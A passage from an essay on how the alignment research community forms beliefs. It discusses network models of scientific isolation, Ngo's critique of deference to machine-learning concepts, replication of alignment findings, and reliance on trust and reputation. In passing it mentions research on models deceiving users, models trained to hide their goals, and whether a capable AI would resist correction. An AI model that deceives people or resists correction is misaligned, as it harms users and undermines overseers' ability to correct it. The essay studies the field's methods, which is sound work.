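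A simpler example shows why. Suppose the established method works 50% of the time and the new one 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. Two groups each try the new method ten times, and researchers abandon it if fewer than half of the trials they know about succeed. If the groups pool their 20 trials, there is a 12.8% chance that both groups abandon it. If they don't communicate, each group has a 16.6% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that both do is only 2.8%.

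Researchers who abandon a good method may never return to it because nobody collects more evidence about it, whereas those who keep using a bad method continue to collect evidence against it.

But an isolated group is more likely to make the mistake than a connected community (16.6% against 12.8%). Isolation helps science as a whole because someone is still working on the better method, but only if the groups eventually compare results. Models of this kind could therefore justify an insulated field of alignment research, but they give no reason to consider that field's own conclusions more reliable.

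The benefit of isolation also depends on how hard the problem is. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that sparse networks did better in Zollman's model only under a narrow range of conditions, with few researchers, small experiments or little difference between the methods. If each group in the example ran 100 trials instead of ten, the connected community would abandon the better method about 0.2% of the time. Two isolated groups would both abandon it about 0.03% of the time, so isolation would save the method in fewer than two cases out of a thousand.

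Alignment is probably closer to the hard case, since the field is fairly small and evidence about very capable systems is scarce. However, the scientists in Zollman's model get direct evidence about the methods they are comparing, while alignment researchers often have to infer how a future system will behave from experiments on a different one. Changing how researchers share results would not solve that problem.

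### Insulation and centralisation

The models and the biomedical evidence seem to conflict only if we treat all closed networks alike. A field is insulated if its members have few ties to outsiders, and centralised if a few people dominate the work inside it. An insulated field could contain twenty rival teams and so not be centralised, while a field with many outside ties could still be centralised if one laboratory's staff appear on most of its papers.

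The scores that Danchev and colleagues used depend on whether the same names recur, so they can't detect insulation. They would be identical whether the authors all came from one discipline or from five. The results therefore provide little evidence about the division between safety and ethics researchers, or about whether alignment researchers cite enough machine learning. Publication records show insulation more clearly than any other structural condition for groupthink, but the replication evidence is mainly about centralisation.

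More contact with outsiders could make a field more centralised. If alignment researchers all adopted the benchmarks and methods of the largest machine-learning laboratories, they would be less insulated, but one bad benchmark could mislead all of them. Less contact could protect an unpopular approach or leave the field's best-known researchers unchallenged.

Danchev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people connected in networks made estimates together. Groups did worse when central individuals dominated, while decentralised networks could produce better estimates than people working alone. This suggests that groups can benefit from communication without giving a few people too much influence.

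### Whether alignment researchers deferred too much

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers listened too much to mainstream machine-learning researchers. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026), he writes that the two communities started with incompatible basic concepts. Machine-learning researchers thought of an AI system's goal as something people specify with a reward function, so even the idea of giving a system instructions in ordinary language made little sense to them. The concept of "situational awareness", a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances, also made little sense to them.

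Language models now follow instructions, and machine-learning researchers have adopted both of the alignment community's ideas. Ngo takes this as evidence that the community's concepts were better all along. He thinks its researchers wasted time translating these concepts for sceptics and sometimes confused themselves. For example, the term "goal misgeneralisation" describes an AI that learns the wrong goal as one that generalises incorrectly from its training, but Ngo objects that the correct generalisation isn't well defined.

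He includes himself in the criticism. He now thinks much less of one of his own papers, which presented the alignment problem in the language of deep learning. He also considers it a significant mistake that he, Open Philanthropy and others pushed so hard for engagement with machine learning's concepts. In his view, young ideas need protection from premature criticism.

*How should novelty be valued in science?* makes a similar case about molecular biology. It follows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn in arguing that scientists must let a hypothesis survive some anomalous results, or they will never find out how useful it is. Competition for novelty makes this harder because it gives rivals a reason to attack new ideas. But the essay also argues that science rewards new claims too much and checking them too little, which counts against shielding ideas for long.

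Ngo concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in existing literature. These benefits are important, given language researchers' complaints about reinvented methods. Transformer makes the critics' case more generally, suggesting that the field escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

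One commenter, leogao, challenged an example of the independent thinking that Ngo admires, the work of writers who explain language models' behaviour in terms of the "personas" they adopt. Leogao doubted that this work had produced anything of value, and three readers marked their disagreement. Leogao also called the work "unfalsifiable just so stories". If leogao is right, protection from criticism has preserved a bad idea, and Ngo has to weigh that harm against the good ideas saved.

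Ngo's examples can't settle the question because he chose them after seeing which concepts succeeded. A fairer test would list the main concepts on alignment forums in, say, 2015, including those since forgotten, and count how many later proved useful. Ngo also mentions a possible exception, in which Owain Evans put an idea about how models reason into machine-learning terms, calling it "out-of-context reasoning". Ngo accepts that this seems to have helped people do interesting experiments.

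Ngo believes that Ilya Sutskever, then a leading machine-learning researcher at OpenAI, moved towards alignment research partly because he began to take situational awareness seriously after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk there. If he is right, this shows the value of contact between the two communities, since a talk helped change the mind of someone with great influence over the field.

Ngo aims the second half of his post at alignment researchers. He says many of their current concepts, including scheming and the probability of doom, are too vague to support clear thinking. He thinks most of the important new ideas come from outside the organisations close to effective altruism, which have most of the money and jobs. His argument therefore supports a more decentralised field, with small groups that can ignore whichever community is dominant, rather than a closed alignment community.

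### Which alignment claims can be replicated

Many alignment findings are about particular models, so other people can check them. If a paper reports that an open model deceives users in a certain situation, another team can download the model and repeat the experiment. This is harder with a company's private model, because outsiders need access and the company may withdraw the version used in the experiment.

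A study like the biomedical one would therefore be possible for part of the field. An outside team would try to replicate many published findings under varied conditions, then compare the success rates for centralised and decentralised groups of authors. If the true rates were 45% and 69%, as at the extremes in the drug-gene data, the team would need about 65 findings from each type of group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

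In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of independent checks. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to exceed 27.8% and concludes that independent verification can't be common.

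The pilot's test is poorly suited to that conclusion. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite their work. Papers could easily score zero even in a field with frequent replications. A better test would be to search the later literature for attempts to repeat each finding. Doing the same search for ordinary machine-learning papers would show whether alignment is unusual.

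Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on several research practices. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published averages are 0.75 for learning from human feedback, 1 for both interpretability and robustness, and zero only for red-teaming. A score of 1 means the practice is present but falls short of the standard, so these results suggest partial verification rather than none.

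Replication by new authors also offers less protection against error if they use the same methods. Suppose five separate teams test the same model, and there is a 20% chance that a quirk of that model produces the effect. The chance that all five are misled is then 20%, the same as if one team had written every paper. Silva found that only 0.8% of the safety papers in ten conferences' proceedings drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Papers by many different authors may therefore rest on a narrow range of evidence.

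Some of the field's most important claims are about systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can directly test, for example, whether an AI far more capable than people would resist correction. Experiments on current models can test parts of the argument, such as whether training can teach a model to hide its goals, but successfully replicating them wouldn't show that a much more capable system would behave the same way. Agreement among independent teams is weaker evidence if they all extrapolate from the same models and the same theoretical arguments.

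Silva found that catastrophic risks are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed work, so replicating that work would mostly test other claims. A high replication rate could show that alignment researchers run careful experiments, but it would not show whether they are right about catastrophic risks.

Replication doesn't guarantee truth, even in ordinary science. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* mathematically models a scientific community that tests competing explanations. It defines reproducibility as the chance that the community's preferred explanation stays the same after a replication, and proves that reproducibility has no causal effect on whether the community eventually settles on the true explanation. A community can keep confirming a wrong explanation if it never tries a better one.

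### Trust and reputation

Publication records also can't show why researchers believe one another. If one researcher cites a forum post because she reran its code, and another cites it because he knows and trusts the author, the citation data will be identical. If ten papers rely on a post that nobody has checked, the ten citations will look like broad support.

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues published fieldwork on AI safety in 2024. It covered online community-building, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, according to Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), where she worked. Navaie reports that they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

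In an interview on *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people build very quickly on one another's forum posts because they consider the problem urgent. A forum used this way resembles the densely connected communities in Zollman's model, where a misleading early result reaches everyone before anyone has time to find an alternative. Readers could correct such a result in the forum's open comments, but only if they check the evidence before building on it.

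Ahmed also described a shared reading list that includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Researchers who took their assumptions from the same few books may never cite those books in a technical paper, so their reference lists could make their thinking look more independent than it is.

No researcher can check everything, so relying on reputation may be reasonable. The biomedical studies give mixed evidence on how well it works. Belikov and colleagues found that neither journal prestige nor institutional prestige predicted whether a claim was correct. In the drug-gene data, claims from prominent journals replicated more often, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when the model included the other predictors. Trust in a colleague whose work one knows well may be more accurate than trust in a journal, but neither study tested this.

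The fieldwork has its own biases. Ahmed is openly critical of the field, and told Overthink that many researchers consider the field's work pseudoscientific. Her team began with projects supported by the FTX Future Fund, a defunct donor tied to effective altruism, so they were likely to find people close to that movement. They started in 2022, before most of the growth in safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Physicists and biologists also trust colleagues with good reputations, so showing that alignment researchers do this too much would require comparing them with researchers in those fields.

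Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that would make trust less necessary. In exploratory work, researchers would only have to label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims used to justify deploying an AI system would have to meet the full code, including independent verification and structured attempts to prove the result wrong. Researchers could give sensitive material to vetted checkers without publishing it.

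The proposal also includes measures to keep people from treating the rules as a formality. A lottery would select some important claims for outside checking, so laboratories couldn't offer only their strongest results. Funders would reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. This would pay for work that researchers otherwise have little reason to do, especially when it might embarrass a colleague or a future employer.

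Independent verification addresses the reliance on trust more directly than a rule about coauthors would, because it shows whether anybody checked the claim. But a separate team may still share the original team's friends, funders and assumptions. The code requires authors to disclose funding and conflicts of interest, which would reveal some of these ties but not remove them, so at least some of the checkers would need to come from outside the community.

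It is also unknown whether following the code would make research more reliable. Navaie plans to compare matched papers that do and don't follow its practices to see which hold up better under replication and later criticism. So far, the evidence shows only that two people can score papers fairly consistently. They agreed on 83% of 24 scores across three papers.
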